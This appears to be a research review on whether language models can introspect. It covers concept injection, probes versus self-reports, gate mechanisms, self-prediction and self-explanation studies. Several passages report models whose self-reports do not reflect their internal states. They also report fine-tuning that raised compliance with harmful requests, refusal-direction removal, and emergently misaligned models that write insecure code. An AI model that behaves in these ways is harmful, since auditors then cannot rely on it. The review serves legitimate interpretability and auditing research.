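Singh and colleagues accept that models detect something and ask what it is. Their "gaslight" condition introduces a concept through the prompt instead of injecting it into the activations. For example, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with sushi and that everything it wants to say relates to sushi. A model that monitors its own activations should treat this differently from an injection, but a model that only notices irregularities might not.

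They first told models that there were two possibilities, an injected thought or no intervention. The table gives the share of replies in which the model claimed a thought had been injected.

| | No intervention | Injection | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injected thought more than four times as often after a gaslight prompt as after a real injection. But the models had no way to report a manipulated prompt, so "injected thought" may have been the closest available answer.

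Singh and colleagues therefore added prompt manipulation as a third option. In one version of this test, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified 40.2% of injections but classed 37.6% as prompt manipulation. They count this as a failure, and the other models did no better.

The failure is a little less clear than it sounds. Llama 70B reported an injection after 17.3% of gaslight prompts and more than twice as often after real injections, though results varied widely between concepts. It also answered that nothing had happened in 55% of gaslight trials, even though the prompt told it to obsess about a word. Qwen2.5-72B gave that answer every time. A model that overlooks evidence in its own prompt is probably struggling with the task as a whole, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it can access its activations.

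A genuine monitor might also detect a signal without identifying its source, just as a person can notice their heart racing without being able to tell whether it's from coffee or nerves. Singh and colleagues concede that even passing the test wouldn't have shown second-order computation. To check whether a model detects interventions or merely large activations, they suggest testing it with large activations but no intervention, and with an intervention that leaves activations small.

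Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. The evidence from open models supports the view that they sense something unusual. Their more specific claim that someone injected a thought may come from the prompt, which tells them to expect one.

### Labels taken from activations

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tried to test self-monitoring without disturbing the model. Their method resembles biofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own heart rate or brain activity. They recorded the model's activations on sentences describing everyday actions, some of them unethical. They then chose a direction in the activations and labelled each sentence by how far its activations lay along it. The model saw a series of labelled sentences and had to predict the label of a new one. It did well above chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it could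 monitor its own activations.

Singh and colleagues point out that a model may also be able to predict the labels from the sentences alone. One of the directions came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, which Ji-An and colleagues had trained to separate ethical from unethical actions. A model could predict those labels by judging the ethics of each sentence. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical labels before training a new probe. This probe still picked out a direction in the activations, but one unrelated to ethics. The models' accuracy fell close to the score from always guessing the more common label.

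Another set of labels came from the direction along which the activations varied most. For these, Singh and colleagues trained probes on layer 0, the numbers that represent each token before any layer has processed the sentence. Using only these numbers, the probes typically predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a 2026 study of conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, a prompt might assert that George Auriol worked in London when the model's stored answer was Paris. The researchers measured how strongly each answer showed up in the activations, sorted the results into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class from examples. Gemma-3-27B predicted the class correctly 48% of the time for its stored answer and 42% for the prompt's answer. A probe given only layer-0 representations of the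 subject and the prompt's answer scored 57% and 50%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probe picks up something as simple as how common the names are.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the prompt's answer and found that the model's predictions shifted to match. Singh and colleagues think this shows that the representation affects behaviour, as representations generally do, not that the model has privileged access to it.

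The shuffled labels may be too harsh a test, though. According to Hahami and colleagues, Ji-An's group found that success depends on how interpretable a direction is and how much of the variation it captures. A model that can monitor only a few meaningful directions could therefore fail on an arbitrary one. Singh and colleagues accept that some version of these tasks might demonstrate privileged access. The published versions don't, because a simple classifier that reads only the input performs as well as the model.

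### True reports by the wrong route

An intervention can also change a model's report without acting through the internal state the report describes. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls this causal bypassing. For example, if researchers put a hint in a prompt, the model may mention the hint whether or not it used the hint. Similarly, injecting a concept may cause the model to name that concept without acting through the state the model reports.

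The post originally made an exception for detection. A vector for "bread" is unrelated to the idea of injection, so it seemed able to produce the report "I received an injection" only through the altered state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites the view that detection is the strongest existing test against bypassing. But the post has since been corrected to say that even detection might not avoid the problem. For example, an injection could shift the model's yes-or-no answers in general, and a correct report needs only the word "yes".

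Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied bypassing in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They fine-tuned small models to report a single internal number, such as the activation of one neuron on a particular word. The reports closely followed the true values on new text. They then overwrote the number while the model was running, which should have changed any report that came from the neuron. The reports followed the new value for some early-layer neurons on words close to the question, with correlations as high as 0.86, but were at chance for late layers and earlier words. In those cases, the models had evidently learned to estimate the number from other information that usually correlates with it.

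Their remedy was to include such interventions in the training. The quantity that training minimises, *L*, becomes

*L* = *w* *L*(natural) + (1 − *w*) *L*(overwritten) + *β* *L*(drift)

The first term is the error in reporting natural values, and the second is the error in reporting values the researchers substituted at random. The third penalises changes to the model's ordinary predictions. Training with all three terms fixed most of the bypassing, with the largest gains in the middle layers. It also improved reports of natural values on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali, where the usual clues were presumably less reliable.

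The skill carried over to new positions in a text but not to neurons or layers left out of training, so a model trained this way can't report on a signal that researchers didn't think to include. Tang and colleagues also allow that the skill could be little more than a probe built into the model, since it translates a state directly into a number. Their result does establish that even very accurate reports on fresh examples aren't enough to show that a report is grounded.

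The examples in a prompt can also make a model's report match its internal state less closely. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad intervened on emotion-like states in three open models and kept the intervention fixed while changing the worked examples. Examples from the wrong source shifted the reports towards that source's answers. Tying the question explicitly to the mechanism reduced the effect.

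### States that nobody injected

A sense that something is odd would help little in reporting ordinary states, because nothing about them is odd. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report on such states. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are. Geiping distinguishes it from introspection because an observer can check it, and looks for something similar in language models.

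The main example is routing. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Geiping asked questions such as which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". Geiping also asked about the model's probabilities for the next token and what it would have predicted if its processing had stopped at an earlier layer.

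Training changes the model's weights, which also changes the correct answers, so Geiping took each answer from the same run of the model that the training step used. Geiping also counted questions less if they could be answered correctly using a simple table of words and their usual answers.

The models learned most of these tasks without losing their general abilities. They could answer questions about words from several turns back and about words in their own earlier answers to routing questions. Where training had changed the correct answer, they mostly gave the new one. Models from three other families, including one with 256 experts per layer, could also report their routing, with varying accuracy. The models seemed unable to learn one task, which was to report how much of the total routing weight the leading expert had received.

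These results show that training can produce accurate reports on ordinary states, but they give little evidence about whether models make such reports without it. They also don't rule out bypassing, because the router's choice depends on the text, and a model might learn to recompute that choice from the text.

Geiping tested this using rounding differences, which sometimes change which of two nearly tied experts comes first, depending on whether the software processes a text alone or in a batch. The text is identical in both cases, so a model can tell which expert came first only by detecting the routing itself. The trained model named one of the two tied experts but could only guess which had come first. This is what one would expect if it were reconstructing the choice from the text, but the differences are so small that a model that could sense its routing might miss them too. Geiping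 also forced larger routing changes, which the text gave no hint of either. Models that had completed both stages of training scored well above chance on these, except when a random expert replaced the top one.

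## Why do models report less than their activations contain?

When a model fails to report a change to its activations, the change may have left no trace, or it may have left one that did not affect the answer. To tell these apart, researchers train a probe to detect the change from the same activations and compare the probe's accuracy with the model's.

### What probes find and models don't report

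Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked each one whether its computation had changed. Control runs had the same question but no alteration. Ferrara scored the answers by how often they pointed more strongly to a change in altered runs than in control runs, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(*g*(altered) > *g*(control)) + ½ P(*g*(altered) = *g*(control))

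Here *g* is how strongly an answer claims a change, and guessing would score 0.5. Two 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.5007 across 11,216 pairs of runs. A smaller test of all eight models gave only 508 usable pairs, and the result was also at chance.

Ferrara trained probes on the altered layer of the same two models. They were right 95.8% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 75% for Mistral-7B, against 50% for guessing. Probes on later layers classified all 48 of their test examples correctly, so the trace of the alteration persisted well past the altered layer.

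Qwen's answers contained a hint of the change. In every usable trial, Qwen said that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 0.86 in control runs and 0.62 in altered ones. The lower confidence could be a side effect of disrupted processing, which might make a model less confident about anything.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, followed this gap through the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. They injected a vector over one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence they had altered. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model scored 11.1%, which is chance. In the finished pretrained model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. A probe could therefore read the location from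 the activations long before the model could report it.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the injection layer. The 89.6% score came from injecting at the first layer, which Rubin and colleagues chose after seeing where the model did best. When they injected at layer 6, the finished model scored 37.7%.

Rubin and colleagues also warn that a model doesn't necessarily use what a probe can decode. Their probe found the right sentence in 37.2% of trials even when OLMo was untrained and its weights were random. An untrained network can't answer questions, so a decodable trace is weak evidence that a model has knowledge it doesn't report. The comparison also slightly favors the probe, which was trained on 288 labelled examples, while the model was given none.

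*Latent Introspection* provides evidence without a trained probe by using the logit lens, which applies the model's own final step, scoring possible next words, to the activations at earlier layers. The researchers injected concepts into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. The probability of "Yes" began to rise at around layer 48, came close to 100% near layer 60, and then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Two larger models showed a similar late drop.

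The researchers suggest three explanations for the drop but tested none of them. Post-training may penalise models for claiming unusual abilities, pretraining text may contain few examples of AI systems making such claims, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious "no".

### A default "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces such a "no" inside Gemma 3 27B. Each layer of the model has attention heads and an MLP, a block that processes each token's numbers separately. The researchers injected concepts at layer 37 of 62, then replaced the output of one later MLP at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Replacing the output of whole attention layers had little effect.

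To see what the MLPs were doing, the researchers used transcoders, separately trained approximations that break an MLP's output into many individual features. They scored each feature by how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No":

score = *a* × *w* · (*u*(Yes) − *u*(No))

where *a* is the feature's activation, *w* is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and *u* is the direction that raises the score of each word. The 200 features with the most negative scores became the candidate gates. Gate features are often most active when there is no injection, and they quieten as the injection grows stronger, whether the researchers add a vector or subtract it. Many of them are also active around negative answers in ordinary text.

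The features that suppress the gates, which the researchers call evidence carriers, are mostly in the layers just after the injection. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and different concepts activate different ones. Some relate to the concept itself, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others relate to interjections and informal turns of phrase. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each contributes a little. On this account, an injection activates the carriers, the carriers suppress the gates, and the model can report a detection because it no longer defaults to "No".

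The researchers tested the account by changing the features directly. In one test, they reset each gate to its value in a run without an injection, so the gates that the injection had quietened became active again. They call this "ablating" the gates, though the term usually means deleting them. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied gate values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, as the account predicts. Resetting only the highest-ranked carriers reduced detection modestly, probably because the evidence is spread across so many.

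The 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection, so Gemma's reports seem to depend more on removing a "no" than on adding a "yes".

This resembles the earlier suggestion that an injection merely weakens a model's initial preference for "no". The researchers ruled out a simpler version, in which some concept vectors point in a direction that favours "yes". For pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, they injected the difference between the two vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. Gemma reported a detection both times in 23.3% of pairs, whereas a single "yes" direction would have worked only one way. But the gates may also produce the "no" answers to ordinary questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. In that case, an injection would be disrupting a general tendency to answer "no", and Gemma would have no special mechanism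 for noticing changes to itself.

### Whether to report, and what to report

Resetting the gates had much less effect on whether Gemma could name the concept. When the researchers started Gemma's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model named the concept 57.7% of the time with the gates intact and 46.2% of the time with them reset.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a similar division in the attention heads of three smaller models, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or at none, and the model had to answer with that token's label, or "none" if there was no injection. Averaged over several sets of labels, the models gave the right label in 44% to 66% of runs with an injection and correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of runs without one.

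The researchers then searched for a group of 32 heads whose outputs could turn reports on or off. These "gate heads" affect whether the model reports any position. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" help select which position it reports. To separate the two roles, they took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

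They also replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, while keeping the router heads' outputs from a run with one. The models then answered "none" much more often. This is better evidence of suppressed information than a probe can give, because the router heads have been shown to affect the answer when the gate heads allow one. A model can therefore have the location in a form it would normally use and still answer "none".

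The two studies may not conflict over attention, even though no single head mattered much in Gemma 3 27B. To report a position, a model has to carry information between tokens, which is what attention does. The head study also changed 32 gate heads together, which could reveal an effect that changing them one by one would miss.

The head study also suggests why models report some concepts more accurately than others. An attention head compares a query *q* from the current token with a key *K* from each earlier token *t*, and attends more strongly where the score is high:

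*sₜ* = *Kₜ* · *q* / √*d*

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key. An injection changes the keys. The main change was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for concepts that the models located well as for those they located poorly, but the queries responded to it 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. How well the gate heads read a change seems to matter more than its size. The main tests used concepts that the models had already located well, so the 44% to 66% is not typical of all concepts.

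### Where the default "no" comes from

Pretrained Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought about as often in trials without an injection (42.3%) as in trials with one (about 40%). The gate pattern is also much weaker in the pretrained model than in the post-trained one.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used OLMo 3.1 32B to find out which stage of post-training causes the difference. The researchers tested the model released after each stage and also trained several versions of their own. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a model that can't distinguish the two kinds of trial scores about zero.

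| Training | Detection minus false positives (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Released model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Released model after DPO | +9.8 |
| Researchers' own DPO, after supervised fine-tuning | +14.4 |
| The same, with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| The same, with reversed preferences | −21.8 |
| Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone | −13.5 |
| DPO on the pretrained model, skipping supervised fine-tuning | +8.4 |

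The effect appears to depend on the contrast between better and worse answers, since training on the preferred answers alone didn't help. Their topic mattered little. Removing any one topic from the DPO data left the effect in place, and training on any single topic produced at least some of it.

The researchers don't know how DPO does this. It may teach models to withhold doubtful claims in general, which would be consistent with the false positive rate falling to about zero at the DPO stage. If so, the default "no" hides some real detections but also makes a "yes" informative, because the model rarely says "yes" without an injection.

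Pretrained OLMo can't tell whether there was an injection, but Rubin and colleagues found that it can say which sentence contained one. They tell the model that something was altered, so it only has to find the sentence that stands out most. To answer a yes-or-no question, the model needs a threshold for how much disturbance counts, which pretraining apparently doesn't provide. Rubin and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't test how yes-or-no detection emerges. Their injection was also unusually strong, at four times the typical size of the activations.

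### What makes models report more

Several quite different changes raise the detection rate.

| Change | Model | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusal direction | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% → 63.8% | 0% → 7.3% |
| Adding one trained vector | Gemma 3 27B | up 74.7 points | stays at 0% |
| Adding an explanatory document to the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% → 39.9% | 0.2% → 0.8% |
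| Fine-tuning on injections | Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 0% after training |

The tests used different prompts and injection strengths, so the rows don't show which change works best.

The first two rows come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Earlier research had found that models' refusals of harmful requests depend largely on one direction, *r*, in the residual stream. Researchers can remove it by subtracting whatever part of the activations lies along it:

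*h* → *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*

where *r* has length 1. The researchers suspected that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts. Training models on answers that affirmed having thoughts raised detection too. They measured the effect of removing the refusal direction at a fairly low injection strength, because the altered model became incoherent at higher ones. The gates still worked without the refusal direction, so refusal seems to be a separate obstacle to reporting.

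For the second row, the researchers trained a single vector and added it to the output of the layer-29 MLP on every input. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 new ones. In training, the right answer was "yes" and the concept's name after an injection, and "no" otherwise. The share of trials in which Gemma both detected and named the concept rose by 54.7 percentage points.

The document in the third row explains how a model could get information from its earlier activations, and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. *Latent Introspection* tried 24 combinations of wording and document, and found that accurate information did not always help a model introspect. The best result, 84% averaged over injected and control trials, came from a vague question about whether any concept seemed particularly salient, asked after a passage of filler text. The explanatory document also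 helped when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

The vague question is also easier, because a model could answer it from the ordinary effect of having a concept active, without noticing that anything had happened to it. Even so, when results vary this much with the wording, failure on one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Ferrara gave every model the same instructions, and most of the alterations, such as setting activations to zero, contained no concept that a model could have called salient, so the chance-level results may not extend to other prompts or to concept injections.

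The last row comes from *Steering Awareness*, in which Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models with LoRA adapters to report injections. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, also named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections after the same training.

The training had side effects. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. With no injection, Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, compared with 1% before. Detecting an injection didn't help the models resist it. All five models that the researchers tested became easier to steer into wrong answers, by 4 to 25 percentage points, partly because they stayed fluent under strong injections that had made the original models produce nonsense.

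### Revealing an ability or creating one

The trained vector is strong evidence that Gemma already had some unused ability to detect injections. The vector is the same on every input, so it can't contain any information about whether there was an injection. Detection rose by 75 points while false positives stayed at zero, so the model's existing weights must have distinguished trials with an injection from those without one. The researchers think the vector mainly makes Gemma report more assertively. Removing the refusal direction is weaker evidence of unused ability because it also produced some false positives.

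A prompt doesn't change the weights, but it can change how likely a model is to answer "yes". *Latent Introspection* also asked questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, injecting an unrelated concept raised the probability of a "yes" to these questions by as much as 25.8 points. The largest rise for questions about injection was 39.1 points, so uncertainty could account for much of that rise. On questions with obvious answers, an injection had almost no effect.

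Fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because an adapter can build new computations as well as use existing ones. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tracked how an injected vector changes as it passes through Gemma 2 9B. In the fine-tuned model, vectors for different concepts start out pointing in different directions and gradually turn towards a shared one, which the model uses to report an injection. The original model transforms the vectors in a similarly regular way, but doesn't turn them towards the direction that triggers a report. They conclude that training redirected a process the model already had.

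The fine-tuned model also detects only a narrow range of vectors. It detected about 90% of concept vectors made by methods closely related to the one used in training, but only 1% to 9% of those made by methods whose vectors point in other directions, even though the researchers had made all the vectors the same size. It also ignored 94% of random vectors, as it had been trained to do. An auditor couldn't rely on such a model to detect an unfamiliar kind of interference.

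*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trained three Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. Guessing scores 10%. The table gives average accuracy across many layers and strengths, with accuracy at the best setting in brackets.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% (15.4%) | 60.6% (100%) |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% (100%) | 34.7% (100%) |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% (100%) | 28.3% (100%) |

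Before training, the two larger models could already do the task perfectly at their best setting, and training extended the ability to more settings. The smallest model was close to chance at every setting, so training seems to have given it a new ability. Its activations probably already contained the location, since even untrained networks contain some information about it, but nothing connected that information to an answer.

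The training carried over, though not reliably, to judging which of two injections was stronger, a task the 1B model hadn't trained on. The model's average score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, just above the 50% expected from guessing, but it reached 100% at its best setting. The paper presents the training as general because of this improvement.

### Most of the computation may be out of reach

Weakening a model's default "no" can't help it report information that has no route to its words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that most of what a model computes has no such route. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that people can consciously access only information that enters a small workspace shared by many parts of the brain.

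The argument relies on the word-linked vectors from the earlier experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported an injected "lightning". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains how the researchers find them. They measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer *ℓ* affects the final layer, then average over positions and a thousand prompts:

*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*), for *t′* at or after *t*

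Combining *J* with the model's word-scoring step gives one vector for each word in the model's vocabulary. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few of these vectors. Anthropic found that only a few dozen concepts are active in the J-space at once, and that it makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity.

When researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared in the J-space before the answer. They replaced it with "rugby", and Claude said rugby. In another test, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, wrote fluent Spanish. Claude still had the information it used to write Spanish, but its report about the language came from somewhere else. A probe trained on Claude's activations might well have found that information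 and made the report look like a failure to disclose it.

The researchers found the J-space by looking for representations that make words more likely, so it is expected to be reportable. Claude's dependence on it for reasoning is more informative. When they suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

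The J-space already exists in the pretrained model, unlike the ability to tell injected trials from controls, but post-training changes what appears in it. When a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a drug without realising the risk, "dangerous" appears in the post-trained model's J-space while the model is still processing the message. In the pretrained model, it appears only after the reply has begun. These results don't mark an exact boundary around what a model can report, because the method finds only concepts that match a single token, and Anthropic describes representations outside the J-space as less reportable rather than unreportable.

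## Do models know things about their own behaviour that outsiders cannot work out?

Researchers test whether a model knows more about its own behaviour than an outsider could learn by watching it. They give an outsider the same evidence as the model and see which does better.

### The cross-prediction test

The current form of the test comes from Binder and colleagues, although Kadavath and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022 when they studied whether models can tell which questions they will get right. Binder's group asked models to predict a property of their response to a prompt they hadn't answered yet. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say "u" when asked for the second character of its response. Other questions asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking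 of two options. The researchers asked for a property because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and simply continue the prompt. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, and the researchers checked its answer by running the prompt in a separate conversation.

Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six other datasets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. An outsider might learn just as much from those examples, so the researchers also trained a second model on the same data about the first.

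| Target model | Accuracy of the target itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the gap. A shortage of data can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. In GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

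The training examples recorded only a model's most likely answer, but the trained models also predicted how likely the alternatives were, which would be hard to learn from the examples alone. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". On questions like this, Llama's probabilities were off by an average of 8.7 points after it trained on its own behaviour, while GPT-4o's were off by 21.3 after it trained on Llama's. Llama showed no clear advantage on questions about ethical choices.

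The researchers also fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new ones.

The failures matter more to an auditor. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked how long their response would be, what they would name the main character of a story, or whether a film review they wrote would be positive. Llama could predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" (74.5%), but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better (76.5%). The training also did not clearly improve results on tests of self-knowledge less similar to the training tasks, such as whether a model can coordinate with copies of itself. Binder and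 colleagues concede that the tasks models succeed at have no practical use, since anyone who wants to know the second character of a response can run the prompt.

### Self-knowledge or resemblance

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that every model is more similar to itself than to any other model. If a model predicted other models' answers by working out what it would say itself, it would be right most often about itself, less often about closely related models and least often about unrelated ones. GPT-4o and Llama are not closely related, so a fairer comparison would use an outside model nearly identical to the one being predicted.

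They tested 21 open models without any extra training, including versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random numbers they started from. To measure what a model knows about grammar, they compared the probabilities it gives to two sentences, of which only the first is grammatical:

Δ(direct) = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

They then asked the model which sentence was better and computed a similar difference, Δ(asked), from the probabilities of its two possible answers. If a model can use its own knowledge of grammar to answer, its Δ(asked) should follow its own Δ(direct) more closely than its twin's Δ(direct).

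Even within a single model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, and being the same model gave no advantage after the researchers controlled for how similar two models were. The result was the same when models chose which of two words should continue a text, even for random strings of words, where no answer is correct and models have more room to differ. The models answered the grammar questions accurately, so confusion about the task doesn't explain the result. They seem to answer questions about grammar with knowledge that is partly separate from the knowledge they use to write.

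The apparent conflict with the earlier study is partly due to a difference in training. Song and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to predict themselves, and Binder's models were also poor at it before training. It remains unclear whether Binder's trained models would keep their advantage over a nearly identical model. Lindsey concludes that models predict themselves best because each has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, but that this does not show they are explicitly aware of their own processing.

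The most similar model an auditor can compare a fine-tuned model with is usually the one it was fine-tuned from, which lacks any behaviour the fine-tuning added. Even if the fine-tuned model's answers about itself only reflect how it would behave, they could still reveal something that the original model's answers can't.

### Training models to explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether models can learn to describe their internal workings, and whether a model explains itself better than another model does. They used standard interpretability methods to find the right answers, then fine-tuned "explainer" models to give them. They left the model being explained unchanged, so a model that explains "itself" here is a fine-tuned copy describing the original.

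One task was to say what a direction in the activations responds to. For a direction active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The researchers fed the direction to the explainer as though it were a word. The table gives scores out of 100 for explaining Llama 3.1 8B. The first column shows how well descriptions of new directions match reference descriptions. The second shows how well descriptions of whole activations, which the explainers hadn't trained on, predict when the model is active in that way.

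| Explainer | New directions | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the nearest training example | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B has no real advantage over its close relatives, as the resemblance argument predicts. The much larger Llama 70B does worse than the small models, even though its score in the table was obtained with a layer that the researchers trained in advance to translate between the two models' activations. Without that layer, it scored 63.9 and 12.6. Since every explainer receives the direction as input, this task mostly tests whether it can interpret the target's internal representations, which close relatives share.

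In another task, which did not involve activations, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and asked how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without it. Before training, Qwen rarely reported that the hint made any difference, and its account was fully correct 8.9% of the time. Training raised that figure to 83.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain Qwen, reached 58.1%. The third task was to predict what would happen if the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations with those from another sentence. Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%.

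These are large gaps on questions an auditor might ask. However, Llama and Qwen come from different families, so resemblance could account for some or all of the difference. Whatever the cause, Li and colleagues also found that a model needs fewer labelled explanations to learn to explain itself, which is useful because they are expensive. With only 0.8% of the training directions, Llama had reached 71% of its final score for describing new ones, while Qwen had reached 35%.

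### Later comparisons

Researchers have since repeated the comparison on other kinds of behaviour, with mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how they would respond if a prompt were changed, mostly using prompts from real conversations. Both improved a great deal, but each did just as well when trained and tested on claims about the other model. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for models explaining themselves, and concluded that the explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself.

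*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models could predict their own behavioural tendencies. When models had only an abstract description of a tendency, their predictions barely correlated with their measured behaviour (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.19 when they also saw a record of their behaviour, but Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. Models also did no better with their own record than with another model's. These results suggest that an auditor with such a record would get better predictions from a capable analyst than from the model it describes.

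By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps a reader predict what else the model will do. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models in other families, including stronger models. Some models may have benefited from seeing their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, had an advantage too. The comparison models again came from other families, so the resemblance objection applies here too. *Me, Myself, and π* also reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, though the ability doesn't readily carry over from one model or task to another.

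Models have the clearest advantage over outsiders on questions about a short, immediate response, such as a single character or the effect of a hint on a multiple-choice answer. This advantage tends to disappear on questions about broad tendencies, which are usually what auditors study.

### Habits that no training example described

Fine-tuning can give a model a habit that an otherwise identical model lacks, so researchers can test self-knowledge without an outsider. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a habit without naming it. Models trained to make risky choices or to avoid risk could say which they tended to do. Models trained to write insecure code could say, "The code I write is insecure."

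Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, explain why these self-reports are more than recitation. The training data contained no sentence such as "GPT-4o is risk-seeking", and the questions included no examples of the habit. Some models also had the opposite habit to others, so a stock self-description wouldn't have fitted both groups.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) provides further evidence. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data makes a model behave badly in general. Such models described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions shifted back after further training realigned them. The effect was clear in models trained on trivia but weaker in those trained on code, which often answered questions about themselves with code.

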